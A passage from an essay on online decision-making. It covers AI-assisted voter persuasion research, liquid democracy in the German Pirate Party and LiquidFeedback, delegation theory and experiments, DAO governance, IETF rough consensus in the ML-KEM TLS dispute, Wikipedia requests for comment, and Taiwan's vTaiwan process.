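Defenders of direct democracy can reply that elections face the same threat. In *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to a model that argued for a candidate in a national election. In Canada and Poland, the conversations moved opposition voters by about ten points. The researchers also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics. If persuasion by machine disqualifies voters from deciding on a law, it is hard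 to see why they should still be trusted to choose a government.

Despite this reply, a vote on a measure is less safe than a vote for a candidate. Party loyalty keeps many people's choice of candidate stable, but they have less to guide them on a measure about an unfamiliar subject. A government that wins by deception also faces an opposition and another election, whereas a law passed by referendum may have no author in office to answer for it. *Will AI Produce a Permanent Plebiscite?*, democracy.community's summary of Altman's essay, lists a cooling-off period as one safeguard. Like the delay Publius wanted from a senate, it would give voters time to discover that the retired soldiers were not real.

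## Delegated voting in the German Pirate Party

The German Pirate Party was founded in 2006 to defend privacy and loosen copyright law. Unlike members of the Five Star Movement, who could vote only on questions their leaders had chosen, any Pirate Party member could put a proposal on the ballot with enough support. This produced far more votes than most members had time for, so the party adopted liquid democracy, in which each person either votes directly or gives the vote to a delegate, who may pass it on. It became the largest test of liquid democracy in politics, and it showed how quickly a few delegates can accumulate many votes.

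### From Miller's proposal to LiquidFeedback

The American economist James C. Miller, who later ran President Reagan's budget office, thought computers would let citizens replace their legislators. In *A program for direct and proxy voting in the legislative process*, Miller (1969) proposed that voters approve all legislation themselves or through a proxy of their choice. He expected this to please both the New Left, which distrusted the establishment, and conservatives, who distrusted a "liberal clique", because it would bypass the intermediaries they disliked.

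Miller's voters could choose different proxies for different subjects and dismiss them at any time. Another economist, Gordon Tullock, had suggested voting by proxy two years earlier, but Behrens (2017) showed in *The Origins of Liquid Democracy* that Tullock's plan had neither feature. In 2002 the computer scientist Bryan Ford described how delegates could pass votes on to other delegates, forming a network. Jan Behrens and three other programmers in Berlin began writing LiquidFeedback, software for such a network, in late 2009. The Berlin branch of the Pirate Party tried it in January 2010, and the national party followed in August.

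### How a proposal became a vote

Suppose a member wants the party to support subsidies for wind turbines. She publishes the proposal under environmental policy, where it needs support from a minimum share of interested members to advance. A guide to a later version of the software gives an example from transport policy. If 28 people have signed up for the subject and 15 others have shown interest in the issue, the proposal needs support from five of these 43 people.

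During the discussion stage, other members suggest amendments and say how much they care about each one, and the proposal's author decides which to accept. Someone who rejects the whole idea cannot rewrite it, but can publish a rival proposal, which goes to the vote alongside the original. When there are several rival proposals, the software orders them so that each camp gets space roughly in proportion to its support and a loud group cannot fill the first page.

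The software then freezes the text to prevent last-minute changes, and members check the final wording. No committee selects the questions at any stage; each proposal must pass a second support threshold to reach the ballot.

Finally, members rank the proposals and mark which ones they prefer to the status quo. LiquidFeedback counts the rankings by the Schulze method, which compares every pair of options and can pick a winner even when majorities form a cycle. For example, 100 voters might prefer wind to solar by 65 to 35, solar to home insulation by 60 to 40, and insulation to wind by 55 to 45. The method measures a chain of victories by the weakest victory in it. Wind beats insulation by way of solar with a strength of 60, while insulation beats wind directly with a strength of 55, so wind wins. Because the software makes all the comparisons at once, nobody can change the result by choosing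 the order of the votes.

The winner also has to beat the status quo, usually by two to one in the Pirate Party. This majority is demanding but does not test for consensus, because the software does not check whether support extends across the party's main groups.

### How a vote travels

A member could appoint a delegate for everything, for one policy area or for a single issue, and the most specific choice applied. Suppose Lena delegates her vote to Jonas in general but to Mira on the environment, and Mira has in turn delegated to Paul. If neither Lena nor Mira votes on the wind proposal, Paul casts three votes. If Mira votes but Lena doesn't, Mira casts two and Paul casts only his own. If Lena votes, the software suspends her delegation for that ballot only. Delegations also count in the earlier stages, so someone who holds many can help a proposal pass the thresholds as well as vote on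 it.

Chains of delegation can form loops. If Mira delegates to Paul and Paul to Mira, neither vote is cast until one of them votes, and that person then casts both. Some members set up such loops on purpose, in case one of them forgot to vote.

### Who held the votes

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) draws on the platform's database from August 2010 to November 2013, almost its whole active life. The data cover 13,836 registered users, 6,517 proposals, 499,009 votes and 14,964 delegations. Most users received no delegations, while 38 held more than 100 at some point. This inequality grew over time. Early on, small circles of members often delegated to one another, but delegations later went increasingly to a few prominent people who did not delegate back.

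The best-known delegate was Martin Haase, a linguistics professor at the University of Bamberg who held no national party office. The magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that his vote was "like a decree".

The powerful delegates rarely overruled everyone else. Kling and colleagues recalculated every result without the delegated votes, and 84.9 per cent of the outcomes stayed the same. Delegates with more votes could have decided more ballots alone, but delegates reversed the result in only about a third of the cases where they could. They voted with the majority more often than ordinary users did. Their votes also kept proposals passing. As members gained experience, the share of proposals they supported in their own votes fell from about 80 per cent to below 50, which would eventually have made two-thirds majorities almost impossible. With delegated votes included, support settled at about 70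 per cent.

Kling and colleagues concluded that the powerful delegates used their votes wisely. They suggested that delegates felt watched, because all votes were public and supporters could withdraw their delegations at once. This is plausible, but the figures are less reassuring than they look. The calculation removes the delegated votes, which assumes that the members who delegated would otherwise not have voted, though some surely would have. It also misses any influence delegates had on which proposals reached the ballot. And changing 15 per cent of outcomes is a lot of influence for a few dozen people whom the party had not elected to any office.

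Delegates also did not closely share the opinions of the people they voted for. Before one member delegated to another, the two had agreed on 61 per cent of the proposals on which both had voted, compared with 51 per cent for any two users. Members seem to have chosen delegates partly for other reasons, such as reputation or expertise. The delegates were representatives who could vote as they chose, though their supporters could dismiss them at any time.

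Grossi and Nitsche (2025), in *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, argue that counting delegations exaggerates a delegate's power, because anyone along a chain may vote and stop the votes from travelling further. Andreas Nitsche is one of LiquidFeedback's developers. If everyone votes directly half the time, a vote that must travel d steps arrives with probability (1/2)^d. A delegate who votes can therefore expect to cast

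1 + Σ(1/2)^d

votes, where the sum covers everyone whose delegation leads to that person. At the end of a single chain of 10,000 people, the total is only about two.

The result is very different when 10,000 people delegate directly to the same person. Half of them will not vote, so that person casts about 5,001 votes. The Pirates' network was moving towards this pattern. Chains also dilute power less when people seldom vote. If each person votes only one time in ten, the expected total at the end of a very long chain rises from two votes to ten. The argument is therefore a reason to worry less about long chains, but not much less about celebrities who attract many direct delegations.

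### Named votes and binding results

LiquidFeedback recorded how everyone voted and showed the record to other members. Its developers saw no other way to let ordinary members check the count. Delegation was another reason for the record, since members who delegated their votes needed to know how their delegates used them. But the Pirates were also Germany's most determined defenders of data protection, and many were appalled that their own party kept a permanent, searchable record of members' political opinions, which a future employer might read.

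The national party compromised by letting members use pseudonyms. This protected members only until someone guessed who they were, and it made eligibility hard to check, as on Nepal's Discord server. In September 2012 the developers publicly distanced themselves from the party's use of their software. Kling and colleagues attribute the restraint of powerful delegates to the same publicity that drove the privacy advocates away, which makes it harder to choose between named and secret votes.

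Members also disagreed about what the votes were for. Under German law, only a party's congress can decide its programme, and the national party treated LiquidFeedback results as an opinion survey that helped prepare for congresses. Supporters wanted a permanent online assembly that could settle party policy between congresses. Opponents replied that it would give power to members with time to spare and to the delegates who already held hundreds of votes. At the Neumarkt congress in May 2013, a plan for such an assembly narrowly missed the required two-thirds majority.

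By then many people had stopped using the platform. Activity had jumped after September 2011, when the Pirates won 8.9 per cent of the vote in Berlin's state election, and again while members prepared proposals for that year's congress. Afterwards the party argued about whether a system with such powerful delegates was democratic, and many users never logged in again. In 2014 the Berlin branch changed its rules so that an assembly held through LiquidFeedback could pass binding resolutions, but the party had few voters left. It had won only 2.2 per cent in the 2013 national election, and in 2016 it lost all its seats in Berlin. Public feuds and a thin programme did the party a great deal of harm, so its collapse is weak evidence against delegated voting, though the platform did not hold the party together either.

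### A trial in Friesland

Friesland, a district of nearly 100,000 people on Germany's North Sea coast, opened its own version of the software, LiquidFriesland, in November 2012 after the district council approved it unanimously. Residents aged 16 or over could make proposals on matters within the district's powers, and the administration could ask for their views on its plans. State law did not allow binding results, so a successful proposal counted as a suggestion to the council, whose members promised to take it into account.

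Few people took part. By May 2013 the district had sent out 706 access codes, and 473 people had used theirs. On average, 22 people voted on each residents' proposal and 28 on each plan from the administration. With so few voters, the district had no use for delegation, which is meant to spare people from having to vote too often. A local Christian Democrat said his party would support an extension only if at least 100 to 200 people took part regularly. Sven Ambrosy, the head of the district, answered that a democracy should not abolish a right because people do not exercise it.

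The platform recorded no activity after April 2015, and the district shut it down a year later. A simpler site for suggestions and complaints replaced it. Residents may have stayed away because the votes were not binding, as Rousseau would have predicted, or because district business rarely interests people. The Pirates' national votes were not binding either, yet they attracted thousands of people who already cared about the outcome.

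### When delegation makes a group less accurate

People usually defend delegation by saying that it gives decisions to those who understand them. Researchers have tested this claim on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a bridge is safe. Many political questions have no right answer, and a voter may sensibly delegate to someone who has similar values but is no better informed.

Suppose nine people vote independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right about 73 per cent of the time, because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. If all nine instead delegate their votes to an expert who is right 70 per cent of the time, the group is right only 70 per cent of the time, because it now relies on one person's judgement instead of nine.

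A little delegation can still help. The next table assumes the expert is one of the nine and the other eight are each right 60 per cent of the time.

| Members who delegate to the expert | Votes the expert casts | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 75.7% |
| 1 | 2 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 3 | 74.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 71.6% |
| 4 or more | 5 or more | 70.0% |

One delegation raises the group's accuracy very slightly, and the second lowers it. Once the expert has five votes, the other members' votes can't change the result. Delegating looks sensible to each member who does it, because each has found someone better informed, but it harms the group when others do the same.

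Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia (2018), in *Liquid Democracy*, proved that this problem is very hard to avoid. In their model, voters belong to a social network and delegate only to acquaintances who are more likely to be right than they are. A delegation rule is local if each voter decides by looking only at his or her own acquaintances. The gain from a rule is the chance that the group is right with delegation minus the chance that it is right when everyone votes directly. They asked for two things:

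- Positive gain: there is a fixed amount γ > 0 such that, for every large enough number of voters, at least one network has a gain of γ or more.
- Do no harm: for any ε > 0, however small, the gain is at least −ε in every large enough network, so any loss shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.

No local rule can satisfy both, as a star-shaped network shows. The person at the centre is right 80 per cent of the time. Everyone else is right two-thirds of the time and knows only that person. In a large electorate a direct vote is almost certain to be right, but if everybody delegates to the centre, the group is right 80 per cent of the time however large it grows.

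The proof also applies to every more cautious local rule, such as one that tells people not to delegate when they know only one expert. Any rule that can improve on direct voting must sometimes tell a voter to delegate, for example when that voter knows ten people and three of them are better informed. It is then possible to build a network in which a huge number of voters are in that position and all know the same three experts. With some fixed probability, all three experts are wrong and decide the result, even though a direct vote would almost certainly have been right. Voters cannot detect this danger because it depends on how many strangers are delegating to the same people.

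Kahng and colleagues avoid the problem by letting a central program limit how many votes any one person can receive. A later paper, *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021), defends delegation without a cap by changing the model. It lets voters delegate to anyone, because people may have heard of experts they do not know. It shows that delegation passes probabilistic versions of both tests if the largest number of votes held by one person grows more slowly than the electorate and delegation raises the average competence behind the votes by at least a fixed amount.

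Several patterns of behaviour meet these conditions. In one, every voter has the same probability, below one, of delegating, and delegates to a randomly chosen person who is more competent. In another, less competent voters delegate more often but choose anyone at random, and the largest number of votes held by one person then grows only logarithmically with the size of the electorate. People might behave in these ways, but the Pirates could see who was already popular, and more and more of them chose the same few people rather than choosing at random.

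Both the theorem and the defence assume that voters make their mistakes independently. If thousands of people have read the same misleading article, their errors no longer cancel out, and direct voting loses much of its advantage. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) therefore restates the two tests for voters whose errors are linked.

### What people do when they can delegate

In theory, sensible voters could find the right balance between delegating and voting themselves. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) studied groups whose members want the same outcome and know who their experts are. They proved that when the other members range from barely better than a coin toss to as good as the experts, some pattern of delegation always beats having everyone vote directly, and nobody gains by departing from that pattern. The improvement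 is small, between one and three per cent in their examples, and it requires most people to keep their votes.

Their first experiment tested whether people behave this way. The 300 participants, mostly students, had to guess which of two boxes held a prize. They worked in groups of five with one expert or groups of fifteen with three. Everyone received a hint and learned how reliable it was. The experts' hints were right 70 per cent of the time, and the others' between 50 and 70 per cent. In some rounds the non-experts could delegate to an expert, and in others they could abstain.

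Ideally, about a fifth of non-experts would have delegated in the small groups and a sixth in the large ones. The actual rates were two to three and a half times as high. Someone whose hint is 55 per cent accurate sees an expert whose hint is 70 per cent accurate and delegates, which would be the right choice if no one else were voting. Abstention stayed close to the ideal rate of about 40 per cent. Abstaining also gives more weight to the better informed, but spreads it among everyone who still votes.

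The differences in how often groups found the prize were too small to be statistically significant, partly because the methods usually gave the same answer. The researchers therefore used the participants' choices to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and looked only at cases where the methods disagreed. Universal voting was right more often than delegation in about 70 per cent of the simulations for small groups and 67 per cent for large ones. It was right more often than abstention in only 44 per cent for small groups and 31 per cent for large ones.

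Exact percentages might have encouraged people to delegate by making the expert look obviously better. In a second experiment, 550 people recruited online watched 300 dots for one second and judged which way a small fraction of them were drifting. Participants didn't know exactly how good they or the experts were, but they still delegated far more often than they abstained. In simulations based on their answers, universal voting beat delegation 87 per cent of the time for groups of five, 97 per cent for groups of fifteen and 95 per cent for a group of 125. Abstention did nearly as well as universal voting.

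The participants did not know one another and could not talk, whereas Pirates could follow a delegate's arguments for months. Mooers and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment by Adam Berinsky and others, in which people who knew one another answered general knowledge questions. They tended to delegate to members who knew more, and votes were less concentrated, but delegation still did not make their groups significantly more accurate than a simple majority vote.

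### Delegation in blockchain organisations

The largest current users of delegated voting are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). These groups control software and sometimes billions of dollars through votes recorded on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Members vote with digital tokens, and anyone can buy more. Many DAOs let token holders delegate their votes.

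*Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) examined 52 decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) with available data on delegates. In the median organisation, the largest delegate controlled about 42 per cent of all delegated voting power, and the ten largest controlled about 98 per cent. Most DAOs require a minimum number of votes for a decision to count. In about two-thirds of the 38 cases that allowed the comparison, the largest delegate held enough votes to meet that minimum alone.

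Wealth explains much of this, since a rich member starts with thousands of votes and a Pirate started with one. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) tries to separate the effect of delegation from that of wealth by comparing the top ten delegates with the top ten people who voted with their own tokens. Delegation raised participation but usually concentrated power further. The gap between the two groups exceeded 5 per cent in a fifth of the organisations and reached 19.5 per cent in Gitcoin. It was negligible in about 40 per cent of the organisations that allowed delegation, often because few members delegated. The one exception to the pattern was 0x Protocol, which lets members split their votes among several delegates.

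Researchers have proposed similar remedies for systems in which everyone has one vote. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) describes a system in which each voter names several acceptable delegates, and a program chooses among them to keep the largest number of votes held by any one delegate small. This is gentler than a cap because everyone still gets a delegate they approve of, but voters give up part of the choice to the program.

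Either remedy can also fail if delegates work together. *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025) found evidence of this at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange run by its token holders. The venture capital firm a16z, an early investor, kept effective control through its own tokens and a network of affiliated delegates who voted the same way. Token holders who thought they had picked an independent delegate may have strengthened the firm they wanted to counterbalance. A cap on each delegate's voting power would not have stopped this, because each affiliate counts as a separate delegate.

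## Deciding without counting votes: internet standards and Wikipedia

An online group that can't tell who is entitled to vote can avoid the problem by making decisions without voting. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for email, the web and much else, has no members, and anyone can join its mailing lists and argue. Wikipedia lets anyone edit, and its editors take harder disputes to open discussions. In both communities, someone reads the arguments and declares a result.

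The IETF judges consensus by whether the group has answered every serious objection, and Wikipedia judges it by which side has the better arguments under the site's policies. Neither community looks for agreement across the main groups in a population.

### Rough consensus

The IETF does its work in groups, each led by one or more chairs. In 1992 David Clark, one of its leading engineers, said that the IETF rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". An early guideline defined rough consensus as the dominant view of the group, and a later version added that 51 per cent was not enough and 99 per cent was more than enough. In RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, Pete Resnick (2014) rejected the idea that any percentage could show that a group had reached rough consensus. He wrote it because he saw working groups drifting into votes,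 and some of his thinking was inspired by a book about the Quakers, who make decisions without voting.

Suppose a group has to choose between two data formats. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, several people will object, and even more may object to format B, so the group seems stuck. Resnick advises the chair to ask who cannot live with A, and why. Some people will merely prefer B. Others will have a technical reason, which the group must examine before either changing the design or explaining why the change is not worth making. For example, engineers may admit that a rival protocol is more elegant but keep the one for which they already have a lot of working code. They have then addressed the objection without accommodating it, and the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

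An objection needs an answer even if the person who raised it gets tired and gives up. Resnick also condemns "horse-trading", in which two people agree to drop their objections to each other's proposals, because it leaves the group with two unsolved problems.

At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against an option, and use the result to decide where to begin the discussion. If A gets the louder hum, the chair can ask A's opponents to explain what is wrong with it. If the hums are equal, the chair can toss a coin to choose where to begin. Resnick warns against treating the hum as a vote, partly because the wording and order of the questions can change the result. Ted Hardie (2013), commenting on a draft of the document, thought humming was also useful because a few very active people, who can easily dominate a conversation, can't easily sound like a crowd.

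Resnick uses two extreme cases to show how rough consensus differs from majority rule. In the first, a hundred people support a protocol, and a few warn that it will congest the network and has no way to slow down when that happens. If nobody answers the objection, there is no consensus. In the second, a handful of experts have considered one member's elegant algorithm and explained why they prefer a well-tested one. The member then recruits a hundred people, mostly colleagues from the same company, to write in support of the elegant algorithm. The chair asks each of them for new information and gets no reply. Resnick thinks the chair can still declare rough consensus for the tested algorithm, although he calls this the hardest decision a chair could face.

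### A dispute over encryption

A dispute that began in April 2025 tested these principles. It concerned Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Quantum computers may one day break the mathematics that TLS has long used to agree on secret keys, so engineers have added a newer method, ML-KEM, that should resist them. A hybrid arrangement uses both methods, so an attacker has to break both. The disputed draft explained how to use ML-KEM alone. Supporters wanted a simpler option for organisations whose security rules call for it. Opponents saw no reason to give up a safeguard that adds little overhead when ML-KEM might have an undiscovered weakness.

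On 1 April the chairs of the TLS working group asked whether it should adopt the draft as an official project. Two weeks later they announced that there seemed to be consensus to do so. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein protested the same day. He argued that the draft had no engineering justification, that it offered no protection if ML-KEM failed, and that accepting it would leave the group with no principle for refusing methods chosen by other governments. David Adrian (2025) replied that Bernstein seemed to want a veto. Another participant thought the three points deserved answers even if people did not agree on them. Resnick's principles also require such answers.

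People soon started counting supporters and opponents. Thomas Bellebaum found 22 participants in favour of adoption and 7 against. The area director, who supervises the chairs, had reported 67 responses, with a "vast majority" in favour.

Bernstein complained to the area director in June. The director refused to process it because Bernstein had included a statement withholding rights that the IETF claims over everything people submit to it. Bernstein then appealed to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists mainly of the area directors. In its response to his *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the IESG rejected the appeal on procedural grounds and told him to file the complaint again, without saying whether there had been consensus. The area director later examined that question, counted 23 people for, 6 against and one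 ambivalent, and backed the chairs.

The last body that could hear the case was the Internet Architecture Board, which denied a further appeal in June 2026. Paul Wouters (2026), the area director in question, reposted the board's clarification on a cryptography mailing list. In it, the board said it had not found that the chairs exceeded their discretion, but noted that Wouters's first account of the responses "did not accurately describe the record". This answer took more than fourteen months and addressed the chairs' powers, not whether ML-KEM needed a backup.

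Meanwhile the working group had moved on to whether to publish the document. Joseph Salowey (2025), one of the chairs, announced in December that there was no consensus, although the largest group of participants wanted to publish it unchanged. Many others wanted revisions, and a few opposed publishing it at all. The chairs asked the author to add text on the reasons to prefer the hybrid. The process worked as Resnick describes, with the most popular option failing because the group still had objections to address.

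A second attempt followed in February 2026. Nadim Kobeissi (2026) asked the chairs to treat his criticism as a "blocking objection", and Adrian replied that rough consensus "is not veto-based". One opponent of adoption accepted that they had lost that decision and wrote that people should not delay publication because they had wanted a different outcome.

By the third attempt, in June and July, each side was accusing the other of packing the discussion. An appeal for support, *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* (2026), told outsiders how to join and claimed that the second round had gone 22 to 21 against publication. A defender of the process replied that this was not a vote and that the chairs could ignore dozens of people who had arrived in July. The response was that the forum is supposed to be open to all, and no IETF policy ranks its participants.

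On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. According to Marin Ivezic's *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026), the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. A European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses. Salowey answered that the emails were public and the chairs did not intend to release more analysis. One earlier critic wrote that the revised draft had resolved his technical objections, but the cryptographer Tanja Lange wrote that none of her concerns had been addressed.

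Ivezic, a security consultant, thinks the result was defensible but faults the chairs for giving a fraction without explaining how they reached it. By Resnick's standard, a fraction could not have settled the matter, and the objectors needed a list of their main points with the group's answer to each. The IESG then invited comments from the whole IETF, and *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) was still a draft in September.

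Nottingham and Resnick proposed clearer rules in *Making Decisions in the IETF* (2026), in the same month as the chairs' decision. When an objection persists, the chair would either uphold it, which blocks the decision, or discount it, and would record the reason. A recorded reason would have given Lange something specific to dispute. The proposal would also let chairs adopt a draft without consensus, which it describes as existing practice. The TLS chairs had announced consensus when they adopted their draft, and Bernstein spent over a year contesting that finding, which the proposed rules would not have required.

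### Wikipedia's requests for comment

Wikipedia editors who cannot settle an argument can open a request for comment, which is unrelated to the IETF documents of the same name. An editor writes a short, neutral question, usually on an article's discussion page, and adds a tag. Software lists the request by subject and notifies some of the editors who have signed up for notices. People then comment, often writing "support" or "oppose" followed by a reason. After 30 days the software removes the tag, whether or not the editors have settled the argument.

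If the outcome is not obvious, an editor who took no part in the discussion can act as the closer. The closer reads the discussion, decides what it supports and writes a summary explaining the result. If the closer finds no consensus, the article usually stays as it was.

Closers have to weigh the comments against Wikipedia's policies, which require reliable published sources and a fair balance of the views found in them. Suppose twelve editors want to include an actor's birth year because readers will look for it, but the only source is a fan website. Five others object that claims about living people need better evidence. The closer should side with the five. If somebody then finds a newspaper interview in which the actor gives her year of birth, the objection no longer holds, however many editors support it.

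Often both sides can cite a legitimate policy. Under Wikipedia's guidance, closers should then judge which view has more support among responsible editors, rather than choose the policy they prefer. The number of supporters therefore matters when the arguments do not settle the question. If a closer imposes a personal opinion, editors call the decision a "supervote" and can ask other editors to review it.

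For *Deliberation and Resolution on Wikipedia* (2018), Im, Zhang and colleagues collected 7,316 requests made on English Wikipedia over seven years and interviewed ten people who often closed them. MIT News reported that about 57 per cent were formally closed. Some of the rest ended informally because the participants already agreed, but about a third of all requests lapsed without resolution.

The researchers identified several reasons. Some editors opened requests with a confusing or slanted question. Some discussions turned into long quarrels that nobody wanted to read, and some subjects interested too few outsiders. The researchers also built a model to predict whether a request would lapse. Campus Technology's *Predictive Model Identifies Wikipedia Arguments that Will Never Get Resolved* (2018) reports that the model was 75 per cent accurate within a week of a dispute's start. A warning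 that early would leave time to invite more people.

Closers are volunteers, and a long dispute can take them hours to read. WikiConference's *Supporting deliberation and resolution on Wikipedia* (2019) describes Wikum, a tool that lets several people summarise parts of a discussion and combine their summaries into a summary of the whole. Early studies with eight frequent closers suggested that it could help. It would also give some of the closer's power to whoever wrote the summaries.

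These decisions can greatly affect people who took no part in them. In June 2024, after one such discussion, Wikipedia's editors declared the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable as a source on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The League protested, and dozens of Jewish organisations asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs the site, to step in. The foundation answered that volunteers make such decisions. Outside organisations that disagree with the volunteers cannot vote them out.

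### Reasons, time and the person in the chair

In a working group, one person who notices a fatal flaw can stop a hundred others until somebody answers the objection, whereas in a referendum that person has only one vote. This is a great advantage when only a few people understand the danger. It also makes fake participants much less useful. Enough false accounts could have changed the winner on Nepal's Discord server, but a competent working group chair would count a thousand identical emails as one argument.

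The advantage depends on the chair. Two honest chairs can disagree about whether someone has answered an objection, whereas any honest person counting votes would get the same result. Resnick accepts that chairs will make mistakes and relies on appeals to correct them. But btw.media, a news site, points out that an objector has two months to file an appeal, while the people hearing it have no fixed deadline and publication does not have to wait for their decision. In 1999 the Internet Architecture Board found that the IESG had taken unreasonably long over an appeal, and by then the contested documents had already been published.

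The IETF has some control over who gets this power. Area directors appoint the chairs, and a committee drawn by lot from experienced volunteers selects the area directors. Wikipedia's closers mostly appoint themselves. Someone who wants a particular result can look for a discussion that could go either way and offer to close it, and the only defence is that other editors may notice.

Both methods also favour people with time. An objector has to follow the discussion, answer replies and perhaps write an appeal in the right form. btw.media notes that even the first step requires working out which decision to challenge, whom to contact and how to separate the complaint from the continuing debate. About thirty people took part in the TLS adoption decision, although billions use the protocol. Most of them argued under their own names, and without a secret ballot an engineer may hesitate to oppose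 a design that her employer wants to sell.

### Could a state decide this way?

IETF engineers disagree about methods, but most of them want a network that is secure and works. Nottingham and Resnick write that theirs is "not a representative process" and that its legitimacy comes from expertise and the success of its output. Wikipedia's editors have likewise agreed to write an encyclopedia, and their policies define what counts as a good argument, so editors who lose a dispute can often see why.

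Suppose citizens are debating an inheritance tax. One side thinks people should be free to leave their money to their children, and the other thinks it unfair that some children start life rich. Even if each side understands the other perfectly, evidence can't show that either has answered the other's objection, and a chair who declared that one side had would be taking sides. The horse-trading that Resnick condemns may even be the fairest solution. If one group cares most about inheritance and another about rural hospitals, each can give way on the issue it cares about less.

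Members of both communities can also leave. Nobody has to implement an IETF standard, and some companies had already built ML-KEM without a backup into their software before the working group decided. In 2002 a group of Spanish-language Wikipedia editors set up their own encyclopedia because they worried that Wikipedia would carry advertising. Leaving can even produce the agreement that these methods depend on. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson found in 2023 that English Wikipedia became much tougher on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories after editors who supported fringe views lost early disputes over ambiguous rules and many of them left or were thrown out. A democracy cannot reach agreement on a shared standard by removing the citizens who reject it.

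The best reply is that a state can use this method without agreement on values if an elected legislature has already settled the purpose of a law. American federal agencies do something similar when they write detailed rules under an act of Congress. They usually have to publish a proposal, accept comments from anyone and respond to the significant ones. The number of comments on each side does not decide the result, and courts can send a rule back if the agency has ignored an important objection.

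A case from 2017 shows why this is useful. The Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, so counting them as votes would have been worthless. But Santa Clara County in California and a few others had warned that providers might slow down traffic that emergency services rely on. In 2019 a federal appeals court ordered the commission to reconsider the repeal's effect on public safety because it had not properly addressed that warning, though the repeal stayed in force in the meantime.

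The judges were also independent of the commission, whereas IETF participants have to appeal to other IETF leaders. The reply is therefore strong for decisions about how to carry out a law, but weaker for choosing the law itself or settling questions that remain after everyone has given their reasons. Congress had passed the underlying act by majority vote, and the five commissioners approved the repeal by three votes to two.

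## Taiwan's vTaiwan process and the path from online agreement to law

Taiwan's vTaiwan process is the best-known attempt to turn online consensus into legislation. People voted online on one another's proposals, and officials then used the points of agreement when they wrote the law. American agencies, by contrast, invite comments on rules they have already drafted. Volunteers still run vTaiwan, but it has had little influence on national law since 2018.

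### From an occupied parliament to a hackathon

In March 2014 students and other activists occupied Taiwan's parliament to stop President Ma Ying-jeou's government from rushing through a trade agreement with China. The protest became known as the Sunflower Movement. On 30 March half a million people marched, according to Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*. A week later the speaker of parliament accepted the protesters' demand for a review process before any vote on the agreement, and they soon left the building.

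A group of volunteer programmers called g0v (pronounced "gov zero") had set up the protesters' communications. The group formed in 2012 and was known for building clearer versions of government websites. In December 2014 a cabinet minister, Jaclyn Tsai, attended one of its hackathons and asked the volunteers to build a platform where the entire nation could discuss policy. They built vTaiwan over the following months. One of them, Audrey Tang, became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016.

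Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes a four-stage process. In the proposal stage, people raised issues at a weekly meeting. An issue advanced only if a government body agreed to take part and the volunteers adopted it. The organisers also looked for issues whose solution had not been decided in advance and where the people most affected already used the internet.

The opinion stage lasted at least a month. Organisers published background documents with a glossary, and the ministry had a week to answer questions from the public. Participants also voted on short statements in Polis, an American program that sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote and highlights the statements that every group supports. vTaiwan's test of consensus was agreement across these groups. Its organisers called this "rough consensus", a term that internet engineers use in a different sense.

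In the reflection stage, officials, experts and representatives of the people affected met face to face. The organisers broadcast the meeting online, and viewers could send in questions. In the final stage, the government turned the results into a guideline, a regulation or a bill, or explained why it would not.

### The Uber consultation

Uber set up a Taiwanese company in 2013, registered it as a data-processing business and recruited people without professional licences to carry passengers in their own cars. In July 2014 thousands of taxi drivers blocked the streets around the transport ministry, and some burned their licences, as Vogt recounts in *The Consensus Algorithm*. Tang later explained that vTaiwan's original method did not work for this dispute because it relied on all the domestic parties reaching agreement in a working group. The organisers therefore opened the question to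 the public on Polis.

vTaiwan's organisers invited taxi and Uber drivers and advertised on social media, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), but participants selected themselves. In *Sorting a Public?*, Moats and Tseng analysed the voting records, which cover 1,737 participants, 196 statements and 47,539 votes. On the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, the organisers said they wanted to find shared opinions, not count heads, and would ask the transport ministry to respond.

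Voting opened on 15 July 2015. Polis found four opinion groups on the first day, three on the second and two on the third, one critical of Uber and one friendly to it. The critical group was about twice as large, according to MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018). Moats and Tseng think the organisers encouraged the split by asking whether UberX, Uber's private-car service, had to obey the same laws as taxi companies, which invites a yes or a no. Yet many statements won votes from both groups.

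By the end, seven statements had almost universal approval. Participants agreed, for example, that the government should set up fair rules, that private passenger vehicles should have to register and that drivers should be free to work with several fleets. One participant, Irvin Chen, suggested using Uber's arrival to make the taxi industry improve its service, and 95 per cent of people across all groups agreed, according to nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*.

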